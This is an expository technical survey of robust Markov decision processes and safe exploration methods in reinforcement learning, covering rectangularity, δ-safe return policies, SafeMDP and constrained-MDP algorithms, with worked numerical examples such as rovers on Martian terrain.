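Robust MDPs are a counterpart to robust control for systems with finitely many states and actions. The planner knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst probabilities in that set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the theory independently.

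The set usually comes from data. The learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and keeps all the transition probabilities statistically compatible with the counts. If the set contains the true transition probabilities with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the policy's true expected cost is at most the worst case the planner computed. The linear design gives the same kind of guarantee.

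### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the expected total cost from state s onwards, where a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, for some γ below 1. In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation defines v(s) as the immediate cost of the best action plus γ times the expected value of v at the next state. The robust version replaces this expectation with the largest one the set allows:

v(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ × max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)v(s′) ].

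Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost and P(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions over next states. The equation describes a game in which the planner picks an action and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, then picks the probabilities.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. A repair costs 10 and takes one step. While the machine works, the operator can run it fast at no cost or slowly at a cost of 1 in lost output. Take γ = 0.9 and begin with a guess of 0 for the working state and 10 for the broken one. One update for the working state gives these costs:

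| Action | Estimated failure probability | Plausible range | Cost with the estimate | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 |
| Slow | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 10 = 1.27 |

A planner that treats the estimated probabilities as exact runs the machine fast, while a robust planner runs it slowly. Each update shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth, and the robust values converge to about 12.4 for the working state and 21.1 for the broken one. With these values, the slow setting is still the better choice.

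With more than two possible next states, finding the worst distribution is a small optimisation problem. For example, if up to 0.1 of the probability can move, the worst distribution shifts that much from the best next states to the worst one. Iyengar found that, for several families of sets built from confidence regions, robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reached a similar conclusion for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

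### Rectangularity

The equation takes the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the set includes every combination of the distributions possible for each state and action, a condition called rectangularity. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every pair (x, y) with x in one interval and y in another.

Rectangularity keeps planning tractable because, once the policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the plausible distributions (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning stays tractable under a weaker condition, in which nature must still choose separately for each state but the set may link the actions within a state. The best policy may then have to randomise. For example, if one of two switches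 starts a pump and the planner does not know which, always pressing the same switch fails in the worst case, while choosing at random works half the time.

For general sets, Wiesemann and colleagues proved that planning is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. Grand-Clément gives a short proof that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard. The proof uses a process that starts at a home state, moves between n states along given links, and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the home state. The set contains every assignment of probabilities to the links for which the probabilities out of each state sum to one, as do the probabilities into each state.

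Nature chooses the transition probabilities to keep the process away from home for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average return time to n steps, so the discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Nature can reach this minimum only if some route along the links visits every state exactly once before returning home. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, nature could choose separately for each state, and the worst case would be easy to calculate.

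Another hardness proof uses a set with many linear constraints that link the states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a milder case, with a single constraint on the whole set. But Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, ignoring points that lie between others and never change the worst case.

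### What the worst case ignores

Rectangularity can make the worst case much worse than any situation that could occur. Suppose a drone crosses two squares. It incurs a cost of 1 if the wind is east in the first square, and a cost of 1 if the wind is west in the second. The wind is east with probability p and west otherwise. The value of p is the same in both squares, but is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected cost of the crossing is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is. A rectangular set allows p to differ between the squares, so the worst case has p = 0.8 in the first and p = 0.2 in the second, which gives an expected cost of 1.6. The planner would then prefer a detour with a known cost of 1.5.

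Iyengar warned that rectangularity is not always appropriate. In his model, nature may also choose new probabilities each time the process returns to the same state, although he showed that this matters little if the policy stays fixed. Keeping the link between states can make the best policy depend on where the process starts. In an example by Grand-Clément, one unknown number governs two states, and the best policy for a process that starts in one of them is not the best for a process that starts in either with equal probability.

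Dividing a linear system's state space into cells, each with its own uncertainty set, would discard the knowledge that made safe exploration possible.

### Testing one action at a time

Without a link between states, the learner has to test each action in each state separately. Suppose an action has failed in none of n independent tries. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability p is the value at which such a run of successes would have a chance of only 5%:

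(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Certifying a failure probability of at most 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 tries without a failure. If a failure destroys the equipment, the test is itself the hazard:

| True failure probability | Chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 3% |

Even an action ten times safer than required has a one in four chance of failing during its own test.

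Testing all 400 state-action pairs of the grid from the introduction takes 1.2 million tries. For all 400 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a standard correction raises the number of tries per pair to about 9,000 and the total to 3.6 million. Even then, a limit of 0.001 per step allows a 63% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a limit of about 0.00001 per step, which takes 300,000 tries of each action to certify.

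Shared structure makes the problem much smaller. If the designer knew that all 400 pairs had the same failure probability, 3,000 tries of any one would be enough. If the risk changed gradually from square to square, the learner could approach a dangerous area and stop before reaching it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow uncertainty that is correlated across states. They note that researchers usually assume independence to simplify computation, but they consider it critical for safety that a learner can find out about a state and action before trying them.

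### Why a worst-case plan does not explore

Iyengar proved that under rectangularity, some optimal robust policy depends only on the current state and the time step. Remembering what happened earlier therefore does not improve the worst-case outcome, so robust planning does not reward gathering information to shrink the set of possible transition probabilities.

In the machine example, the robust policy always chooses the slow setting. If the estimates are correct, this costs about 11.6 in total from the working state, compared with 8.3 for the fast setting. The operator never finds this out, because running slowly produces no data about running fast. Replanning after every step doesn't help, since the range for the fast setting stays at 0.05 to 0.2. In a stable linear loop, a little input noise would supply the missing data, but trying an untested action in an MDP may cause an irreversible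 failure.

In the two-switch example, memory can help if the planner knows that one switch always works and the other never does, but not which is which, because a single try reveals the answer. Grand-Clément uses an example of this kind to show that a policy with memory can outperform every policy without it. But if the first switch may work with any probability p between 0 and 1, and the second with probability 1 − p, the worst case is p = 0.5. Both switches then work equally often, so nothing the learner could find out would improve its choice.

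A designer could try to restore exploration by rewarding the learner for visiting poorly known states. Moldovan and Abbeel object that it seems impossible to use Nilim and El Ghaoui's method to constrain safety while optimising a separate exploration objective. The robust Bellman equation has only one objective, so the designer would have to add the exploration bonus and the crash penalty together.

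Suppose the limit on the crash probability is 1%. In one state, an action has a worst-case crash probability of 5% and an exploration bonus of 6, so the penalty for a crash must exceed 120 to deter the learner. In another state, an action has a worst-case crash probability of 0.7%, which is within the limit, and a bonus of 0.5. For the learner to take this action, the penalty must be below about 71, so no single penalty gives the right decision in both states. Robust planning also uses the probabilities that are worst for the sum, which need not be the ones that make a crash most likely.

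### Learning a robust policy by trial and error

A separate line of research combines robust planning with exploration, but its purpose is to train a policy in one environment, such as a simulator, that will also work in a real environment that differs somewhat. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, study how much training this takes when the learner can't choose its starting state. They allow each transition distribution to differ from the training one by a total-variation distance of up to ρ, which means that at most ρ of the probability can move to other next states. Their regret compares the worst-case values of the policies used in training with the best possible worst-case value, so it does not measure what the learner loses during training.

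They prove that, without further assumptions, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the learner never improves. Their example has a good state, which earns a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which earns nothing. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the process always stays there. In the worst real environment, it falls into the bad state with probability ρ at each step. One of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the learner cannot find out which because it never visits the bad state in training.

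Let ρ = 0.1, and suppose that in training the better action leads back with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Choosing the wrong action lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 per episode. A learner that can only guess loses 0.04 per episode on average, which adds up to 40 after 1,000 episodes and 40,000 after a million. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift. It persists even if the training environment leads to the bad state with a tiny probability such as 2^(−H), where H is the length of an episode. For H = 30, that probability is about one in a billion.

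The difficulty disappears if the worst-case value of the worst state is zero. This holds, for example, if a crash ends all further reward. Nature then does the most damage by moving the probability ρ to that state, where the learner's actions no longer matter. The rest of the calculation involves only states that can occur in training. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret over K episodes grows as √K. To find a policy within ε of the best worst-case value, it needs about

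min(H, 1/ρ) × H²SA/ε²

episodes for S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the grid with 400 state-action pairs, episodes of 20 steps, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 1.6 million episodes. With ρ = 0, it is 3.2 million. A larger ρ makes the problem easier because it limits how much the values of different states can differ.

Lu et al. apply the method to a warehouse that must order stock without knowing how demand will change. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they list several extensions from 2025. Among these, Ghosh et al. and He et al. study other kinds of uncertainty sets, and Farhat et al. study settings with several decision-makers.

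The algorithm explores optimistically by computing an upper bound on the worst-case value of each action and taking the action with the highest bound, which favours actions it has rarely tried. Nothing limits how often the learner crashes while it collects data. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a physical machine would go through the dangerous part of learning before its policy became robust.

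## Exploring so that a way back remains

Many learning algorithms for finite MDPs explore by giving the learner a bonus for actions it knows little about. R-max, a standard example, adds a bonus as large as the highest reward in the MDP. There are proofs that such learners will soon perform well, but as Moldovan and Abbeel point out, almost all of them assume ergodicity. This means that from any state some policy eventually reaches any other state, so the learner can recover from every mistake. A linear system with unlimited inputs comes close to this, since a good controller brings the state back from anywhere. But after a helicopter crashes, the learner can't visit the states it has yet to explore, so the proofs don't guarantee even that it will learn.

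### Getting home with a stated probability

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the learner to policies that keep a way home open. The learner starts in a home state and holds a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It explores with an outbound policy until an operator recalls it at a random time T. It then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

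E[h(S_T, π_r)] ≥ δ,

where S_T is the state at the time of recall and h(s, π_r) is the probability that π_r ever reaches home from s. The expectation covers both the learner's uncertainty about the MDP and the randomness of the run. For convenience, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so γ = 0.99 gives an average run of 100 steps.

In most physical systems, the designer has to accept a δ below 1. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration* (2023) gives the example of a solar-powered lunar rover. The number of faults on a drive follows a Poisson distribution, which has no maximum, so no policy is certain to bring the rover to safety. A planner can only maximise the probability of reaching safety.

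The definition averages over models, whereas a robust MDP uses the worst one. With δ = 0.98, the learner may disregard a model it considers 1% likely, even if it would never get home in that model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the initial belief is. The definition also averages over recall times. If γ = 0.99, a plan that ends in a trap after 400 steps can still meet the 0.98 threshold, because fewer than 2% of runs last that long. A learner that replans as it goes can still turn away before it reaches the trap.

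### Three simpler definitions that fail

The simpler approach of giving the learner a list of safe states and forbidding the rest does not work in general. Moldovan and Abbeel show this with a small MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take a risk. Suppose a patch of sand traps a rover with probability 0.1 at every crossing. A rover that crosses once and waits on the far side until it is recalled gets home with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A rover that keeps crossing back and forth eventually gets stuck. At δ = 0.8 the first policy is safe and the second is not, so the patch cannot be classed as safe or unsafe without knowing the policy.

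Control engineers define safety by regions of the state space, which is correct when disturbances are bounded. In the linear example with disturbances of at most 0.5, the controller u = −x keeps the state within ±0.625 forever. Being inside this region carries no risk, however many steps the system spends there. When each step carries some risk, as with Gaussian disturbances and a fixed limit, the total risk grows with the number of steps. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel recommend using a list of safe states when an expert can write one. Experienced pilots, for example, can specify ranges of pitch, roll, height and speed from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down.

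The definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy for the whole belief, because it isn't enough for a return policy to exist in each possible MDP. For example, a crater might have two exits, one firm and the other a trap, with the learner giving each exit a probability of 0.5 of being the firm one. A return policy exists in both cases, but any policy the learner can choose without knowing which exit is firm gets home only half the time.

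The remaining shortcut is to judge safety in the average MDP, using the expected transition probabilities. This replaces the learner's uncertainty about a fixed fact with independent randomness at every step. Suppose the way home leads up a slope that the rover can either always climb or never climb, again with equal probability. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 regardless of earlier failures, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%, and the descent looks safe. In reality, the attempts either all succeed or all fail, so the chance of getting home is 50%.

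### Computing a safe plan

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables so that every clause holds, where each clause offers three alternatives. They build an MDP in which the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three states, one for each alternative, and the learner can move on from a state only if its alternative is true. The learner believes that all assignments are equally likely. It travels to the far end of this chain and waits there to be recalled. Its chance of getting home is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

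With 20 variables, a single satisfying assignment has a probability of about one in a million, so the hard part is distinguishing a tiny chance of return from no chance. A learner can avoid this problem by calculating a lower bound on its chance of return. A plan is safe if its bound is at least δ, but the learner will also reject some safe plans because their bounds fall below δ.

The bound uses the average MDP after all, but with a correction. Let P(s′) be the true probability that an action leads to s′, let p(s′) be its average under the belief, and let V(s′) be the true probability of getting home from s′. Replacing P with p introduces an error of E[(P(s′) − p(s′))V(s′)] for each possible next state. The learner does not know V, but V lies between 0 and 1, so the sum of these errors is never lower than

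σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))].

This number is zero for an action whose effects the learner knows, and negative otherwise. Adding it to the reward at every step in the average MDP gives a value that never exceeds the true expected chance of returning.

If the rover can climb a slope with probability 0.8 and a failed attempt leaves it in place, the correction is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. In the average MDP, the rover always gets up eventually, after an average of 1.25 attempts, so the bound is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method overestimates the risk by a factor of two. For the slope with even odds, the bound is zero.

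At each step the learner does the following:

1. It updates its belief and calculates the average transition probabilities and the corrections σ.
2. It solves an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching home and σ for every step before that. The solution is the return policy, and its value v(s) is a lower bound on the chance of getting home from s.
3. It solves a second MDP for the outbound policy, which maximises reward plus exploration bonus under the constraint that the expected sum of γᵗ[(1 − γ)v(s) + γσ(s, a)] is at least δ.
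4. It takes one action and starts again.

The factor 1 − γ in the constraint is the chance that the recall comes at that step. Both problems are linear programs. Safety is a constraint and the bonus is the objective, so the designer doesn't need a penalty that weighs crashes against exploration, as they would with a robust MDP. The solution to the constrained problem often chooses among several actions at random, which in practice made the learner wander aimlessly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the learner take the safest of the actions that the policy proposes.

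The published algorithm makes the current state the new home each time it plans. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, as Turchetta and colleagues later noted. If each of 100 successive plans carried an independent 2% risk of not being able to return, the chance of getting back to the original starting point would be only 13%.

### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids whose squares had random heights from 1 to 5. A rover could move to a neighbouring square unless that square was more than one level higher, so it could go down any cliff but not always climb back. When it entered a square, it saw the heights of all the surrounding squares. It earned a bonus for each new height a move would reveal.

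The explorer without a safety constraint often dropped into a pit before seeing the whole map. The safe explorer refused drops with no known return path, but sometimes accepted them later, once it had seen a way back from another side. On random grids of 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, some of them blocked by walls, the safe explorer uncovered a larger fraction of the map than R-max and a similar Bayesian method. Safety helped exploration here, though it usually conflicts with efficient exploration, because a learner that got stuck learned nothing more.

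The second test used a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares 20 metres wide. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It began with a rough map from orbital images and could measure heights remotely, with less accuracy at greater distances. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each run reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty.

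| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A safety level of 1.0 was impossible because some uncertainty about the heights always remained. A rover that judged safety in the average MDP, at a level of 0.98, did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the failure in the counterexample about averages also occurs on realistic terrain. At 5.9 seconds per step, planning the whole run at the 0.98 level takes about a day.

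The learner could judge squares it had never entered because it could see them. A square's height also determines whether moves into it from all the neighbouring squares will succeed, so seeing it once shows the outcome of several transitions. The algorithm can also run on a belief without such links between states, but it could then prove few actions safe. The theorem about the correction guards against overconfidence but does not guarantee that the learner will explore everything it safely could.

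### A known map with unknown hazards

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove that their learner explores everything it safely could, but they need stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the transitions, which are deterministic. It is not given the safety function r(s), which must stay above a threshold at every state the learner visits. The learner can take noisy measurements of r at those states.

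Because the safety function r is smooth, measurements at visited states also give information about unvisited ones. As in the continuous-state methods, a Gaussian process gives a confidence interval for r at each state, and a known constant L limits how fast r can change with distance. Suppose the threshold is 1 and r changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If r is at least 1.3 at one square, every square within three metres is at or above the threshold. If later measurements raise the lower limit to 1.5, the radius grows to five metres.

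A state above the threshold may still be a bad place to go. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes islands of safe states that the agent cannot reach without crossing unsafe ones, and basins of safe states that it cannot leave once it enters. SafeMDP, by Turchetta and colleagues, therefore visits a state only if it can get there from the states it has already certified and return to them, passing only through safe states. Because the transitions are known, a simple graph search can check this. This avoids the large linear program that Moldovan and Abbeel's method solves at every step.

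SafeMDP identifies the certified states where a favorable measurement could enlarge the safe set. It takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of these and measures there. It stops when the uncertainty at all such states is below a chosen accuracy ε.

The theorem has two parts, each of which holds with at least a probability chosen in advance. The learner never visits a state below the threshold. After finitely many measurements, it has also certified every state that any learner could safely reach if it knew r only to within ε at the states already certified. The number of measurements t needed satisfies

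t/(β_t γ_t) ≥ C·N/ε²,

where N is the number of safely reachable states, C depends on the measurement noise, γ_t measures how much t measurements can reveal about r, and √β_t is the half-width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations. A rougher safety function has a larger γ_t and takes longer to explore. The learner must start from a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move among freely.

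The confidence intervals used in the proof are far too wide to use in practice. After 100 measurements, with a permitted failure probability of 5%, the formula for β_t gives a half-width of more than 360 standard deviations even if γ_t is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues set β_t to 2 in their experiments, which gives a half-width of 1.4 standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

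That test also used a map of Mars, divided into one-metre squares and covering a 120 by 70 metre area with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. The rover could damage itself by attempting slopes above 30 degrees, so the algorithm allowed only climbs of up to 25 degrees to leave a margin. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action.

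Each variant tested for comparison omitted part of the method. A rover that respected the slope limit but ignored the need to return soon reached a state it could not safely leave. One that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A random explorer also attempted an unsafe climb. A rover that obeyed both requirements but simply measured the most uncertain safe transition stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The researchers found that they had to tune the Gaussian process to the terrain for the rover to stay safe and explore satisfactorily.

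SafeMDP maps the whole safe region, even parts the learner doesn't need. Wachi and colleagues add an unknown reward, and their learner explores only where doing so could increase its reward. It plans twice, once as though all uncertain states were safe and once as though they were all unsafe, and a large difference between the two values marks a region worth investigating. In 100 simulated grid worlds, it collected 77% of the reward that a learner with full knowledge would have collected, compared with 74% for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 70% for SafeMDP. It explored 7.4% of the states, compared with 8.6% and 10.6%. Rewards varied widely between runs, so the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method may not be meaningful. Wachi and colleagues also exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as rocks and cliffs, which can't be predicted by assuming that safety varies smoothly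 between states.

### Unknown transitions without randomness

SafeMDP assumes known transitions, so it would be of little use to a robot that doesn't know where its actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption but keeps the transitions deterministic. It also needs no safety function. It defines a state as safe if the learner knows enough to return from it to an initial safe set in finitely many steps.

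Here the transitions themselves are smooth, and the designer supplies two constants, L_s and L_a, that bound how much outcomes can change. Taking the same action from two states a distance d apart leads to states at most L_s·d apart, and changing the action by e moves the outcome by at most L_a·e. Each observed transition therefore confines the outcome of every other state-action pair to a ball, and the true outcome lies where all the balls for that pair overlap.

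Suppose a robot moves along a line, positions from 0 to 2 are safe, L_s is 1.5 and L_a is 1. The learner has observed that the action −1 takes the robot from 2 to 1.2. From 2.4, the same action must lead to within 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 of 1.2, so the robot will land between 0.6 and 1.8. All of these positions are safe, so 2.4 is safe too, although the robot has never been there. The same reasoning certifies every position up to about 2.53. From 2.6, the robot could land anywhere between 0.3 and 2.1. The learner has now certified all of these positions, so 2.6 is safe as well, although the robot may need a second step to get back below 2. From 2.9, the robot could land as low as −0.15, which the learner has not certified, so it can't yet certify 2.9.

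Bıyık and colleagues prove by induction that every state added in this way is safe, because every possible outcome of the chosen action is a state the learner has already certified, from which it can return. The learner explores by the same rule, trying an action only if every possible outcome is a safe state. The guarantee is certain, not probabilistic, as long as the constants are not too small.

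To learn quickly, the algorithm picks the untried action with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about all transitions per step needed to reach and try it. In one simulation, a robot jumped along a line that became muddier with distance from the centre, and far enough out it could not move at all. Random jumps soon stranded the robot, while the algorithm kept it mobile and enlarged the safe set faster than the two other cautious strategies did.

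In the other simulation, the ground rose from a flat centre to a crest on each side and fell away more and more steeply beyond it. The robot had only enough power for short jumps, so it could not get back once it had gone too far down an outer slope. A strategy that maximised the immediate growth of the safe set extended one edge to −6.2 and then stayed near it, so the other edge reached only 1.7. A strategy that aimed to reduce uncertainty did better, but no strategy certified the whole safe range of ±6.6 within 600 actions. The theorem guarantees safety but not complete exploration, and the researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the coarse sampling of states.

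Both tests had a single state variable. With more variables, the number of states along the edge of the safe set grows exponentially, and the learner has to explore that edge piece by piece because it never extrapolates beyond what it can prove from the constants. Random transitions are a more basic obstacle, because one observation no longer determines what an action does in that state. Bıyık and colleagues expect that the method would lose its certainty if it were extended to such systems.

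## What a guarantee for general decision processes would require

In a general MDP, no learner can guarantee both safety and near-optimal performance without further assumptions. For example, if a machine has one untried button that might cause harm or might give the highest reward, the learner can't find out which without pressing it.

Suppose the machine produces 0.1 units per step. Pressing the button permanently raises output to 1 unit per step in process A but destroys the machine in process B, and the two processes are otherwise identical. A learner that must be safe in B may press the button with a probability of at most, say, 1% over the whole run. Until it presses, its data have the same distribution in both processes, so its chance of ever pressing is at most 1% in A too. It therefore loses an average of at least 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.89 units per step in A, no matter how long it runs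 or how well it computes.

A theorem that promises both safety and good performance has to change at least one premise of this argument:

- Prior knowledge excludes B.
- Some safe observation has a different distribution in A and B, so the learner can tell them apart before it presses.
- Pressing in B is tolerable now and then, because an operator can repair the machine or the safety limit allows a few failures.
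- The learner competes only with policies that it could verify as safe, so 0.1 units per step counts as good performance in A.

Brunke and colleagues argue that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. In a linear system, the same matrices A and B determine the response to every input, so small inputs show what a large one would do. A comparable guarantee for other processes requires an uncertainty set that contains the true process, structure that carries information from safe actions to untried ones, a known safe policy, a worst case that a computer can find, and enough information inside the safe region.

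### A set that contains the true process

For finite MDPs, counting supplies the uncertainty set. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, consider a learner that acts in K episodes of H steps. If it has tried an action n times in some state and at some step of the episode, and a fraction p̂ of the tries led to s′, the set contains every probability within

√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n)

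of p̂. Here L = log(2SAHK/δ) for S states and A actions. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true transition probabilities lie in the set in every episode.

This works for any finite MDP whose state the learner observes and whose probabilities stay fixed, but it takes a lot of data. In the grid with 100 squares and four actions, with a million 20-step episodes and δ = 5%, an action that has never failed needs about 124,000 tries before the set excludes failure probabilities above 0.001. For an untried action, the margin is greater than 1, so the set excludes nothing, and both A and B remain in it.

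### Structure that reaches untried actions

A linear MDP has transition probabilities of the form

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′).

The learner knows the d features φ, which describe each state and action, but not the functions μ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that rewards and safety costs are also linear in the features. The learner must keep the safety cost of every action it takes below a limit τ. In every state, it knows one safe action and that action's cost.

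For example, suppose a valve can be open by any fraction α, with features 1 − α and α. The cost limit is 0.5, the closed valve has a cost of 0.1, and the fully open valve may have a cost of up to 1. The learner can safely open the valve to α = 0.44, since 0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 1 is just under 0.5. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner can use 100 measurements at this setting to estimate the cost of the fully open valve with a standard error of about 0.023. If the true cost is 0.4, the learner can then be confident that opening the valve fully is safe, although it has never done so.

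The valve can stop anywhere between closed and open. Amani and colleagues similarly require that, for every action, all the feature vectors on the line between its own and that of the known safe action also belong to available actions. They give an example without this property, in which there are only two actions and both are safe. The known one earns nothing and the other earns 1, but because no actions lie between them, the learner repeats the known one forever.

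Under these assumptions, the learner has a high probability of never violating a limit, and its regret over T actions is of order κ√(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is 1 plus 2H divided by the smallest gap between the limit and the safety cost of a known safe action. For H = 20 and a gap of 0.4, κ is 101. In simulations with five features, the learner had no violations in 10,000 episodes. An ordinary learner that subtracted a multiple of the safety cost from its reward violated the limit, and larger multiples reduced both its violations and its reward.

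Amani and colleagues also give a version that needs no intermediate actions. It chooses among actions at random and limits only the expected cost of the choice. Opening a valve by 1% and opening it fully with 1% probability have the same expected cost here, but if a fully open valve causes an explosion, the random choice has a 1% chance of causing one.

Despite the name, a linear MDP has no counterpart to the stability of a linear system. Every finite MDP is a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, so processes A and B are linear MDPs. Under a fixed policy, the state probabilities evolve through a fixed matrix, as the state of a closed loop does. But this matrix has a spectral radius of 1 for every policy, whether the machine runs forever or breaks down on the first day. The states are also only labels, so they cannot return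 towards zero as the state of a stable linear system does.

The running example is also not a linear MDP with finitely many features. Each value of 1.2x + u gives a bell curve with a different centre, and no finite set of functions can produce all of these curves as weighted sums. Amani and colleagues instead get safety from the known safe action. They assume one exists in every state, which excludes states from which every action leads to harm, such as a position beyond 5 in the example with limited inputs.

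### A known safe policy with room to spare

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) requires less prior knowledge. The learner is given one policy whose expected total cost per episode, c₀, is strictly below τ, the limit that makes the MDP constrained. It knows nothing else about the transitions at the start, but with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses respects the limit.

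The two-process argument fails here because of the gap between c₀ and τ. Suppose a destroyed machine counts as a cost of 1, the limit is 0.01 and an operator replaces the machine before the next episode. Even if B is the true process, the learner can press the button in one episode out of a hundred on average, so it will soon find out whether B is true. "Zero violation" means that no policy the learner uses has an expected cost above the limit, which still allows some machines to break. If the machine can't be replaced, the learner needs a way to return to where it started, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety, or a limit it can verify before acting.

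The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of poorly known actions and a penalty to their estimated cost. It uses the known policy until that policy's penalised cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose penalised cost is within the limit.

The penalties are so large that they can keep the learner on the safe policy for an extremely long time. On the grid, with episodes of 20 steps, a safe policy that follows a fixed route and a limit 1 above that policy's cost, the formulas keep the learner on the route for about 300 billion episodes. When Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm, it kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, also penalises uncertain costs, but its planner may use the most favourable transition probabilities in the uncertainty set,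 which encourages enough exploration to offset much of the caution. DOPE has a regret bound smaller by a factor of √S and did much better in their simulations.

If the learner knows c₀ but not a policy that achieves it, Liu and colleagues guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. For the same grid, that constant is on the order of 10¹³, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a single episode can exceed the limit by at most 20. Cautious episodes can also offset dangerous ones in the total.

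| | Known at the start | Limit applies to | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, safe policy known | safe policy and its cost | expected cost per episode | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀) | none |
| Liu and colleagues, no policy known | cost of some safe policy | expected cost per episode | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀) | bounded total |
| Bura and colleagues | safe policy and its cost | expected cost per episode | H³S√(AK)/(τ − c₀) | none |
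| Amani and colleagues | safe action in every state and its cost | cost of every action | κ√(d³H³T) | none |

The table omits logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with the length of the run.

### Worst cases that a computer can find

With a known safe policy, both Liu and colleagues' algorithm and DOPE plan by linear programming. Liu and colleagues' program has on the order of SAH variables, or 8,000 for the grid. Without a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which takes less computation. DOPE can search its whole uncertainty set efficiently because the set is rectangular. But the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

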